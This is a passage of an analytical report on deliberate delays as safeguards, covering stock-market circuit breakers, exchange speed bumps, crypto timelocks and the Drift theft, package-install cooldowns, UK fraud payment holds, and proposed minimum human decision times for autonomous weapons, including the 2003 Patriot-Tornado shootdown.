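The market-wide system that the working group describes tracks the index only from 9:30 a.m., so it does not protect people in the overnight share trading that several US exchanges have sought permission to offer. Index futures already trade overnight under CME's own limits, which capped overnight falls at 5% until October 2020 and now cap them at 7%.

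### Four halts in ten days

The S&P 500 has triggered the current rule on four days, all in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. It compared the four halt days with January 2020, when markets were quiet, and with the other, more turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Prices were more volatile on the halt days than in either period, but settled soon after trading resumed. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many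 shares as a normal opening in January.

None of this shows that the halts reduced volatility. Neither comparison period includes a day when the index fell 7% and trading continued. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, usually the most volatile part of the day, so prices would probably have settled somewhat later in the morning even without a halt. The group concludes that volatility returned to January levels, but its detailed figures show this mainly for exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). The volatility of other shares settled at about the level of the other turbulent days. The group consisted of the exchanges that run the halts, advised by large trading firms and investors.

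Global Trading reports that research for the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body, also found better market conditions after the US halts. The researchers compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no difference. This comparison helps in judging whether index funds matter, but it can't show the effect of a halt because trading stopped in both groups.

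The March halts provided a rare measurement of how long people take to stop a market by hand. CME didn't receive the automatic signal that stopped the share exchanges, so its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then halted futures manually. On all four days the call was already open when the index's fall reached 7%, and the staff knew what to do. It still took them about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

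### Pauses in single shares

Nasdaq had 1,513 single-share trading pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, enough to analyze statistically. Hautsch and Horvath studied 195 of them, in shares that traded often enough to measure. They compared these with 1,755 occasions between January 2009 and May 2010 when the same shares moved more than 5% in five minutes but trading continued because the pause rule didn't exist yet.

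For about half an hour after a pause, prices were about twice as volatile as after the earlier price moves. The gap between buying and selling prices was about 20% wider for at least an hour. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) conclude that pauses help the market find a price during the break but cause extra volatility afterwards.

The main threat to this result is that the paused shares may have had bigger shocks. Under the 2010 rule, a share had to move more than 10% to be paused, while a 5% move was enough to enter the comparison group. The 2013 rule is also stricter than it looks, because a price that climbs steadily for five minutes has to rise more than 10% before it is 5% above its own five-minute average. Hautsch and Horvath checked that volatility, trading volume and trading costs were similar overall in the two periods, but that doesn't show the individual shocks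 were similar. They also left out any pause that came within two hours of the next one, which probably removed some of the cases where pausing worked worst.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found the opposite in Tokyo, using a cleverer comparison. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, and each limit covers a range of share prices. If the limit is 30 yen for all shares between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, trading pauses after a move of about 3% for a share at 1,010 yen, but about 2% for one at 1,490 yen. If both are due to open 2.5% lower, only the second pauses, for a reason unrelated to the news. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to estimate the effect of pauses in the 500 largest listed companies between 2014 and 2021.

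A pause is estimated to reduce volatility by about 31% over the next 30 minutes and by about 10% over a half-hour that starts 90 minutes after the opening.

The method measures the effect only for shares so close to the limit that a slightly different limit would have changed the outcome. Most of these cases are ordinary mornings when the price moved 2% or 3%. Nearly all the pauses studied happened at the opening, when traders already expect to wait for a price. The benefit was smaller for highly volatile shares, after price falls, and on days when the whole market had moved sharply overnight. Tokyo's pauses therefore seem to help least in the conditions that US regulators designed theirs for. Both studies may be right about their own markets.

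*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), examined trading halts on European exchanges using a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments from April to December 2016. According to The TRADE's *ESMA study finds circuit breakers significantly widen bid-ask spreads*, volatility fell after a halt and the market's ability to find a price didn't suffer, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply. The fall in volatility is weak evidence on its own that halts calm markets, because prices usually settle after an extreme moment anyway.

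Europe might allow a better comparison. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023) reports that exchanges' settings differ significantly even for the same instrument, so a share could pause on one exchange while it trades on another. But sellers could also move to the exchange that is still open, as in the two-market model described earlier.

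### When one pause leads to another

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a night of falling prices around the world, US exchanges paused trading more than a thousand times in hundreds of shares and funds, many of them several times. Part of the trouble was how trading restarted. Exchanges used collars, which limited how far the price in an opening or reopening auction could be from a reference price. For example, if buyers and sellers would have met at $30 but the collar stopped at $33, trading started at a price that was still too high, fell again, and could trigger another pause. Funds were especially vulnerable, because it is hard to value a fund while many of the shares it owns aren't trading.

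Nobody can say how that morning would have gone without pauses, because they affected so many securities at once. The March 2020 halts offer some evidence about reopening procedures. By then, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange extended a reopening auction when its price fell outside the collar, the allowed price range, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds listed on the exchanges with extensions were less likely than Nasdaq-listed funds to pause again within five or 30 minutes of reopening. The exchanges list different funds, which could explain some of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted the same approach.

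### Do prices rush towards a threshold?

The magnet effect is hard to test because a price can appear to speed up as it nears a limit even when it is moving at random and nobody is rushing to trade. If researchers look only at the occasions when such a price hit the limit, it will on average have been twice as far away four minutes before the hit as one minute before. It therefore covers as much ground in the last minute as in the previous three. This pattern comes from selecting only the paths that reach the limit.

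Studies that look only at the approach to a halt are hard to interpret. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine market-wide halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that prices accelerated before the limit. But trading volume fell in most cases, whereas a rush to trade before a halt should have raised it.

China's market-wide circuit breaker is the most cited example of a magnet effect. Under the rule, which took effect in January 2016, trading halted for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and closed for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and it reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule from the following day.

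*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) compares index futures on those four days, up to the first halt of each day, with the ten trading days before. Sudden price jumps occurred in 1.6% of minutes with the circuit breaker and 0.5% without it. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the threshold, but not in a period without a circuit breaker when the index had moved just as far. Trading volume rose near the threshold while the number of waiting orders stayed about the same, as you would expect if people were hurrying to sell. But the price trend and ordinary volatility didn't change near the threshold.

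The evidence is limited because there were only ten jumps in the four days. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news at the time, but investors had other reasons to sell. The yuan was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January.

Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found signs of a magnet effect among buyers too. China also limits how far a single share can rise in a day. A few shares reached that limit while the rest of the market collapsed, and they moved towards it faster when a market-wide halt was close. By one measure, the limit's pull was six times as strong once the index was within 3% of the threshold for a halt. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, add that the halts made the market take longer to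 find a price and contributed to volatility.

China's thresholds were also very close together, as they had been in the United States in 1997.

| Halt | First threshold | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | Reached the next threshold in 24 minutes; market closed for the day |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached it in about 6 minutes; closed for the day |
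| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Reached it in about a minute; closed for the day |
| US, March 2020 (four days) | 7% | 13% | Never reached it |

SEC staff thought the close spacing of the halt thresholds in 1997 might have added to the selling after the first halt. Investors in China had the same reason to hurry, because a further 2% fall would stop them from selling until the next day. In March 2020, the American market could fall another six percentage points after the first halt before trading stopped again, and the second halt would have lasted only 15 minutes.

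Setting halt thresholds close together can also cause a second halt without any magnet effect. After the four US halts, the index fell 1.0, 2.6, 5.2 and 2.8 percentage points past the 7% threshold. With China's two-point spacing, the market would have hit the next threshold on three of those four days even if traders had behaved the same way.

The working group sees no evidence of a magnet effect, in which selling speeds up as a halt approaches, at 7% or 13%. It points out that the index kept falling after the 7% halts and so was not particularly tied to that level. This suggests that the falls to 7% weren't just a rush to sell that reversed once trading resumed, but it is little evidence of how fast people sold before the halts. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, so traders had no time to rush.

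Only the 18 March halt followed a slow decline, with the index falling for about two hours before it was down 7%. In the five minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's. On 11 March, the index fell 6.1% and then turned back. Both days are evidence against a strong magnet effect, though two days is a small sample.

For single shares, Hautsch and Horvath found extra volatility in the half hour before a pause, and wider gaps between buying and selling prices from about 45 minutes before. They attribute this to the magnet effect. But a US pause depends on how far a price has moved in the last five minutes, so traders can't predict one 45 minutes ahead. They might know that a share is volatile enough to make a pause likely, but the early difference seems at least as likely to mean that the paused shares were already in more trouble than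 the comparison group. Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect in Tokyo's opening auctions.

The case for a magnet effect is strongest where the next halt is close and will last all day, as in China. It is weak for 15-minute halts with widely spaced thresholds.

### What people do during a pause

Traders can usually still send and cancel orders while trading is stopped, as in CME's five-second pause. Hautsch and Horvath found that the number of waiting orders dropped just before a pause and recovered during it. Nasdaq traders normally cancel more than 80% of their limit orders. They cancelled about 70% of the orders they sent during a pause, and cancelled only 30% to 50% before trading resumed, so most of these orders were serious offers to trade.

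Many of these orders went against the price move that had caused the pause, with more selling after a sharp rise and more buying after a sharp fall. For shares that had fallen, the orders collected during the pause implied a higher price, but the price tended to drop back once trading resumed, although results varied widely between shares.

Kasahara and Yamada could follow each order in Tokyo. An opening pause there ends as soon as buyers and sellers meet within the permitted range, which widens every three minutes. On 13 March 2020 Toyota's shares were due to open at 5,850 yen, after closing at 6,309 the day before. Trading began nine minutes later at 5,926 yen, so new orders had recovered about a sixth of the fall. Across all the pauses, the average recovery was about a seventh. It came mainly from new orders against the move, although some people also cancelled orders that would have pushed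 the price further. Most of the new orders were at better prices than the market was offering, so they moved the price.

Neither study shows whether a person or a program sent an order, but the timing gives some clues. Most of the price adjustment came early in the US pauses, and Hautsch and Horvath conclude that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts. Half of Tokyo's pauses lasted three minutes or less. A trader who already follows the share could decide that quickly, but someone who first has to find out what has happened probably couldn't. After the flash crash of 2010, trading firms' staff spent about 15 minutes on checks before prices returned to normal. So a five-minute pause seems long enough for professionals and their programs to reset, but too short for most other people to make a decision.

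An older study suggests that more time before trading resumes leads to calmer markets. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) examines halts for company news. When trading resumed the same day, after dealers had five minutes to post prices, volatility was more than nine times its normal level and the gap between buying and selling prices more than doubled. When trading resumed the next day, after dealers had 90 minutes to post prices, volatility rose much less and the gap hardly changed. But traders in the second case also had a whole night to digest the news, so the difference can't all be due to the 90 minutes.

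The length of a trading halt varies between exchanges. Japanese index futures stop for ten minutes, as they did on 7 April 2025 after the United States announced new tariffs. The US halt lasts 15 minutes, long enough for a fund manager to phone a trader, but in March 2020 traders couldn't always use all of that time. For shares listed on its BZX exchange, Cboe rejected new orders until five minutes before trading was due to resume. Some firms were also unsure at first about the different exchanges' rules for sending and cancelling orders. This improved with practice, and shares reopened fastest on 18 March, though it probably helped that the market fell more slowly that day. The five busiest trading firms had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the openings, so the halts didn't obviously bring in people who trade less often.

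CME has since changed its rules so that index futures resume trading ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before shares, which lets investors see futures prices while deciding whether to buy or sell. During the March 2020 halts, they had no trades in US index futures to guide them.

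## Measured effects of deliberate delays, from microseconds to days

A trading halt begins only after prices have moved sharply, but other delays apply to every action of a certain kind. Of these delays, the shortest described here lasts 350 microseconds, on a US stock exchange, and the longest lasts about seven days, on some blockchain payment systems.

Delays of a few milliseconds or less protect slower computers from faster ones, while delays of hours or days give people time to find out what is about to happen and object. People often confuse these two purposes, but evidence that one kind of delay works is no reason to expect the other to work.

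### Speed races in London

In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, fast firms race to trade at outdated prices and ordinary investors pay for the race. How much they pay is hard to measure, because ordinary market data record successful trades and cancellations but not the attempts that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that include the exchange's replies to these failed attempts. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages.

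In the study, a race meant that at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded while at least one failed. Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next participant by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange slightly earlier, but the exchange's computers happened to process the winner's first.

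Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those 100 companies. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later. Six firms won 82% of all races. These six did 80% of the trading against other people's offers in races but had posted only 42% of the offers, so most of the money moved from everyone else to them.

Altogether the races cost other traders about half a basis point (0.005%) of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid just over three basis points in total to trade immediately, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races, such as frequent batch auctions, would cut that cost by 17%.

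"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that firms racing to trade first compete for about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it is scaled up from nine weeks of London data. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race, and it excludes futures, currencies and options, where firms also race.

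### IEX and its coil of fibre

Some exchanges have tried to protect slower traders with a speed bump instead of auctions. Investors' Exchange (IEX) sends incoming orders and outgoing messages through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

The coil mainly protects "pegged" orders, whose prices IEX's own computer adjusts to follow the rest of the market. Suppose the best buying and selling prices are $10.00 and $10.02, and an investor leaves a hidden order to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. Prices elsewhere then fall by two cents, so her order should move to $9.99. Without the coil, a fast firm that saw the fall before IEX did could sell to her at $10.01, two cents too high. The coil delays the firm's order by 350 microseconds, so IEX has moved her price by the time it arrives.

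The SEC approved IEX as a national exchange on 17 June 2016, in *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC*. Other exchanges and trading venues must generally honour the best prices that an exchange displays. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves IEX National Securities Exchange and Issues Interpretation*, the SEC decided that this requirement should apply even to prices that traders could reach only after a delay. Opponents had argued that IEX's delay would create outdated prices and openings for manipulation.

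The physicist Neil Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, raised a different worry, that nobody knew how a deliberate delay at one exchange would affect the whole network. He examined half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor, during which three batches of delayed price reports came out. A few milliseconds after each batch, the pattern of price movements changed, and in one case the price collapsed. He suspects that programs relying on the slower reports mistook each batch for a burst of new activity. This single example predates IEX's delay and shows only an association, but it suggests that delays can cause trouble when they release many messages at once.

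### Toronto's random delay

IEX delays almost everyone's messages, but TSX Alpha in Canada let some traders avoid its delay. From 21 September 2015, it held incoming orders for a random time between one and three milliseconds. Traders who posted offers of at least a minimum size, usually 500 or 700 shares, could pay a higher fee to place and cancel those offers without waiting.

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, studied 232 Canadian shares before and after the change. Suppose a pension fund wants 5,000 shares and several exchanges, including Alpha, each offer 1,000 at the best price. Its broker's program sends an order to every exchange at once, and the orders go through immediately everywhere except Alpha. A fast firm with an offer on Alpha sees those trades, guesses that someone is buying a large amount and that the price will rise, and cancels its offer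 while the fund's order there is still waiting.

Before the change, orders that used up all the shares on offer at the best price got 85% of those displayed on Alpha, compared with 34% afterwards. Alpha changed its fees at the same time and stopped being covered by the rule that makes other venues honour its prices, so either could have caused the drop. But Chen and colleagues also compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly the same fees and no delay. Trading cost about the same on the two exchanges when Alpha had no exempt offers, but when it had them, offers vanished far more often on Alpha than on CX-2, which suggests that the delay was responsible.

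The gains and losses were uneven:

- **Fast firms that posted offers on Alpha** gained most. They could avoid the large orders and trade with small ones, which are less likely to come just before a price move.
- **Slower firms that posted offers on Alpha** earned about 0.65 cents a share less than on CX-2, since the fast firms left them the worse trades.
- **Firms posting offers on other exchanges** faced more of the large orders, and their losses to price moves rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents a share.
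- **Large investors** found it harder to buy or sell what the screens showed.

Small investors' orders, which one exchange can usually fill, were more likely than large orders to go through on Alpha. But the average cost of trading there rose by 0.58 cents a share after fees.

It is less clear whether the whole Canadian market got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that total trading costs rose, while a study by Canadian regulators and the central bank found no evidence of harm to the market overall. These findings can be partly reconciled, because a delay that moves money from large investors to fast firms may hardly change a market-wide average. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes the evidence on speed bumps as mixed.

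### The delay the SEC refused

In June 2019 the US exchange Cboe EDGA proposed to hold incoming orders that would trade immediately for up to four milliseconds, while firms with offers already posted could change or cancel them. Futures trade near Chicago and most shares trade in New Jersey, and fast firms send prices between the two by microwave. XTX Markets, a trading firm that supported the plan, said the delay would cancel out the advantage of microwave over ordinary fibre. Asset managers and the trading firm Citadel Securities opposed it, according to *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020).

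EDGA's main evidence came from July 2019 trades in a large S&P 500 fund in which the firm that had posted the offer tried to cancel it within four milliseconds but failed. The price moved sharply against the firm just after these trades. EDGA took this as a sign that fast firms were exploiting outdated prices. Critics replied that ordinary investors sending a large order to every exchange at once would produce the same pattern. If so, the delay would mostly help firms avoid trading with real buyers, as in Toronto.

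On 21 February 2020 the SEC rejected Cboe EDGA's proposed delay. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) found that EDGA had not shown how large the problem the delay was meant to solve was on its own exchange. EDGA had also assumed, without evidence, that the fast firms used microwave links and the firms posting offers used fibre. The SEC also objected that the delay would apply to every stock, including those with no related futures contract in Chicago.

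The firms that gained the extra time had no duty to offer better prices in return. EDGA expected competition to make them do so, and said that only trying the delay could show whether it would. It is hard for an exchange to prove a benefit before it is allowed to test for one, though a short trial in some shares might have produced the evidence.

Citadel Securities also gave the SEC its own figures for Toronto, which suggested that four years after the change, 70% to 80% of the shares on offer at Alpha still disappeared before large orders could reach them. Citadel had an interest in the outcome, but its figures are close to Chen and colleagues' result.

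Delays like these are too short for a person to decide anything. Johnson puts the limit for human response at about one second, which is nearly 3,000 times as long as IEX's delay and 250 times as long as the one EDGA wanted. A one-sided speed bump does give one side time to refuse a trade, but only a program can act that quickly, and the people on the other side learn of the refusal when their order fails.

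### Drift and the missing timelock

Delays that give people time to act are much longer. Software on a blockchain often holds its users' money, and a small group may have the power to change the software's settings. A timelock delays those changes, commonly by a day or more, which is long enough for somebody to object or for users to withdraw their money.

Drift, an exchange for cryptocurrency futures on the Solana blockchain, removed its timelock five days before a theft. Two signatures from its five-member Security Council were enough to change the exchange's settings. Drift put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean actors.

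The security firms BlockSec and QuillAudits pieced together the events from the public record on the blockchain:

1. Between 23 and 30 March 2026, the attacker set up accounts that allow somebody to sign a transaction and submit it much later. Solana's ordinary transactions expire within a minute or two.
2. Two council members signed transactions without realising what they did, probably because of misleading requests.
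3. On 27 March Drift moved its council to a new arrangement with no timelock.
4. On 1 April the attacker submitted the signed transactions and took over Drift's administration in two quick steps.
5. The attacker made a nearly worthless token count as security for loans, deposited a large amount of it, and borrowed real assets against it.

According to Halborn's *Explained* (2026), the attacker emptied Drift in 31 withdrawals over 12 minutes, or about $24 million a minute. BlockSec wrote its account before Drift published a full report, so some details could change.

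Drift had a consent rule, and the two signers had as long as they liked to read what they were signing. They failed for much the same reason as the pilots who approved clearances without seeing everything the automation would do. A timelock adds an exception rule after the consent rule. If the takeover had been delayed for 48 hours, the other three members could have seen it on the blockchain and refused it, even though two members had already approved it.

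It is unclear whether they would have noticed. By the day of the theft, the attacker's preparations had been visible for more than a week, and the removal of the timelock had been visible for five days. QuillAudits says its monitoring service would have raised alerts about both, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

A timelock also delays repairs. If a programmer finds a flaw that lets anyone withdraw other people's money, a two-day wait gives thieves two days to read the proposed repair and work out the flaw. One remedy is to let a few people stop the software immediately but not change anything else. Stopping it still inconveniences users who want their money, but a thief who gained this power couldn't use it to change the rules.

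The share of harmful changes that timelocks catch is hard to measure. A theft like the one at Drift causes a measurable loss, but a change cancelled on the first day leaves little trace, and some cancelled changes would have been harmless.

### A week to dispute a payment record

Some payment systems process transactions away from a main blockchain, which is cheaper, and regularly post a summary of the results to it. They treat each summary as correct unless somebody proves it wrong within a challenge period, typically about seven days.

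The watchers are mostly programs that repeat the calculations and compare the results. In principle one honest watcher is enough, because it can win a dispute by proof without a majority. A computer can check a summary quickly, but most of the week is there because an attacker may keep the objection off the main blockchain for a while, and the people who run the watching programs may need to repair them or organise a response.

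Honest users who move money back to the main blockchain wait for the whole period, even if nobody disputes anything. At 5% annual interest, a week's delay on €10,000 costs about €9.60. A business that needs the money today would lose more, and can pay somebody to advance it. The fee is then a rough measure of what the delay costs, much as *c* was in the window model.

### Waiting before installing new software

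Programmers build most software from packages that others publish on public registries, and their tools can fetch new versions automatically. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can therefore reach thousands of projects before anyone has looked at the new version. A waiting period, or "cooldown", makes the tool ignore any version younger than a set age.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that the programmer William Woodruff examined ten attacks of this kind and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have protected projects from those eight. Two other accounts give times for three particular attacks:

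| Attack | How long the malicious versions were available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns* |
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours | GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* |
| axios, March 2026 | Hours | Schneider |

A one-day wait before installing new versions would have outlasted all three attacks. In the Nx attack, thousands of developers had passwords and access keys stolen within a few hours. An attacker published the malicious versions at 22:32 UTC. The package registry, npm, learned of them at 02:44 and removed them within an hour, but developers whose tools installed the package that evening had no chance to refuse it. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* recommends waiting a week and gives one day as the minimum that would have stopped the axios attack.

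Woodruff's eight out of ten comes from a small sample of discovered attacks, so it can't be taken as a catch rate for all attacks. The sample leaves out any attack that stays hidden for a year, and a seven-day wait doesn't stop those. Attackers can also adapt by publishing code that does nothing for the first eight days.

Somebody else also has to find the problem during the wait. Automatic scanners check new packages, and publishers may notice a version they didn't release, even if nobody installs it. But some problems are found only because someone uses the software. A user discovered the xz-utils attack after noticing that logins had become slower, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*.

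If more projects wait before installing a package, fewer can notice a problem early. Suppose 1,000 projects install a package on its first day, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of spotting something wrong. The chance that at least one does is 86%. If 95% of projects wait a week, only 50 install it each day, and the chance that somebody spots the problem by the end of the week is about 50%. This calculation ignores scanners and publishers, which probably find most attacks, but it suggests that Woodruff's count, which dates from when few projects waited, may be too optimistic if most do.

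Cooldowns delay repairs for honest users. If a new version fixes a flaw that attackers already use, a seven-day wait leaves the project exposed for a week. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a waiting period can't tell an urgent fix from a malicious release. Sonatype sells tools that try to distinguish the two, but the objection is sound. A project can exempt security fixes, but it then needs a trustworthy list of them, since an attacker could label a malicious version as urgent.

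Despite these limits, the idea has spread quickly among package tools. Willison lists pip, the standard installer for Python packages, which added a cut-off date in January 2026, and npm's own installer, which added a minimum age in February. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits before it proposes ordinary new versions. Developers had little reason to hurry, since most new versions contain nothing they need on the first day.

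### Holding suspicious payments

A suspicious payment is harder for a bank to handle than a suspicious package because the customer has already approved the payment and wants it to go through. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money herself, for example by posing as her bank or her builder.

UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold one for up to 72 more hours, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. To do so, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day, and it must need more time to question the customer or somebody else. It may hold the payment no longer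 than necessary.

If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for a delay and can then hold the money until the end of Friday. In that time an employee can phone the customer, and perhaps the receiving bank. The minister responsible said the aim was to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent", according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time*. The delay alone won't do this, because the fraudster can keep talking to the victim during those three days. The customer needs information she didn't have when she approved the payment.

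Holding only suspicious payments delays few honest customers. Suppose the payment office's software flags 58 of its 2,880 daily transfers, including eight of the ten frauds. Then 50 honest payments wait, instead of 2,870 under a delay for everyone. But the two frauds that the software misses go through without delay, and some of the eight victims may insist that their payment is genuine. If half of them do and the bank releases their payments, it stops four of the ten frauds.

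The FCA's *FG24/6* (2024) explains when banks may hold a payment but gives no figures for frauds stopped or honest payments delayed. An accompanying rule, in force since 7 October 2024, requires banks to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which people are tricked into sending money. A bank that expects to pay for a missed fraud but not for a late house deposit may hold too many payments, so regulators would need both figures to judge whether the holds work.

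### Delays by length and purpose

| Delay | Length | Purpose | Who or what watches | Evidence | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEX's coil | 350 microseconds | Protect slower computers | The exchange's pricing program | The mechanism is clear; effects on the whole market are uncertain | Slightly later trades |
| TSX Alpha's random delay | 1 to 3 milliseconds | Protect firms that post offers | Fast firms' programs | Large orders got 34% of displayed shares, down from 85%; market-wide effect disputed | Large investors and slower firms lost |
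| Cboe EDGA's proposal | Up to 4 milliseconds | Protect firms that post offers | Firms' programs | None in use; SEC refused it | Critics expected vanishing offers |
| Package waiting period | 1 to 7 days | Give people time to object | Scanners, publishers, early users | Eight of ten known attacks lasted less than a week | Late security fixes |
| UK payment hold | Up to 72 extra hours | Give people time to object | Bank staff and the customer | No published catch rate in the FCA's guidance | Late payments for honest customers whom the bank suspects |
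| Timelock | Often a day or more | Give people time to object | Council members, users, monitoring services | Drift lost about $280 million five days after removing its timelock | Slower repairs |
| Challenge period | About 7 days | Give programs and people time to object | Programs that repeat the calculations | Depends on at least one working watcher | A week's wait for withdrawals |

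## Rules and proposals: a minimum time to object, or limits set in advance

UK banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, but a missile crew that sees a threat approaching may have a minute or less to decide. For decisions that fast, some people want the law to guarantee a minimum time for the person who must approve the action. Others propose deciding in advance, building an emergency stop for the whole system, or not using the machine at all.

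### Five seconds before a weapon fires

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. ARI argues that people who supervise fast machines tend to approve whatever the machine recommends, and more so the less time they have to decide. Current US policy calls for appropriate human judgment but doesn't define it, so an officer who glances at a recommendation and approves it may be complying.

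Commanders could waive the minimum, and it wouldn't cover systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. A tank's defences against rocket-propelled grenades have to act within milliseconds, so a five-second wait would make them useless. The armed forces could also require a longer wait, for example where many civilians are nearby.

ARI bases its five-second figure on two kinds of research. By its reading of driving studies, people taking over an automated car can't build even minimal awareness in under three seconds, and their understanding improves until about seven. In combat studies, soldiers became much worse at identifying targets when position data reached them about ten seconds late.

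The driving studies support a minimum above three seconds, but they give no reason to choose five seconds over a longer time. Drivers needed about eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian, and people's judgements of other cars' speeds were still improving after 20 seconds.

The combat studies don't establish an upper limit either, because they tested the effect of old data, and an operator who waits 15 seconds in front of a live screen has newer data at the end than at the start. The stronger reason to keep the pause short is that an enemy might act faster. ARI concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes a similar point about missile defence, where involving a person slows the system and makes an interception less likely.

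A minimum time also doesn't settle whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless somebody objects.

### The Patriot missile case

ARI's main example is from 22 March 2003, when a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. ARI says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile hitting it. But according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, 12 times ARI's minimum.

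The crew's main problem was bad information. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The British inquiry found several causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio signal, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
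- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of who was flying where.
- The crew's training had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. This is good evidence for waiting, but the benefit would have come from new data, and nobody knows whether five seconds would have been long enough for it to arrive.

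ARI's rule might not even have applied, because it exempts weapons that intercept incoming missiles and the computer had reported an incoming missile. A machine that mistakes an aircraft for a missile would also remove the delay meant to catch the mistake. To avoid this, the exemption would have to depend on something other than the machine's classification.

The crew had also followed their rules. US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

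*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes a pause that Patriot commanders introduced after the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which follows a consent rule, and an automatic mode, which follows an exception rule. Commanders left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

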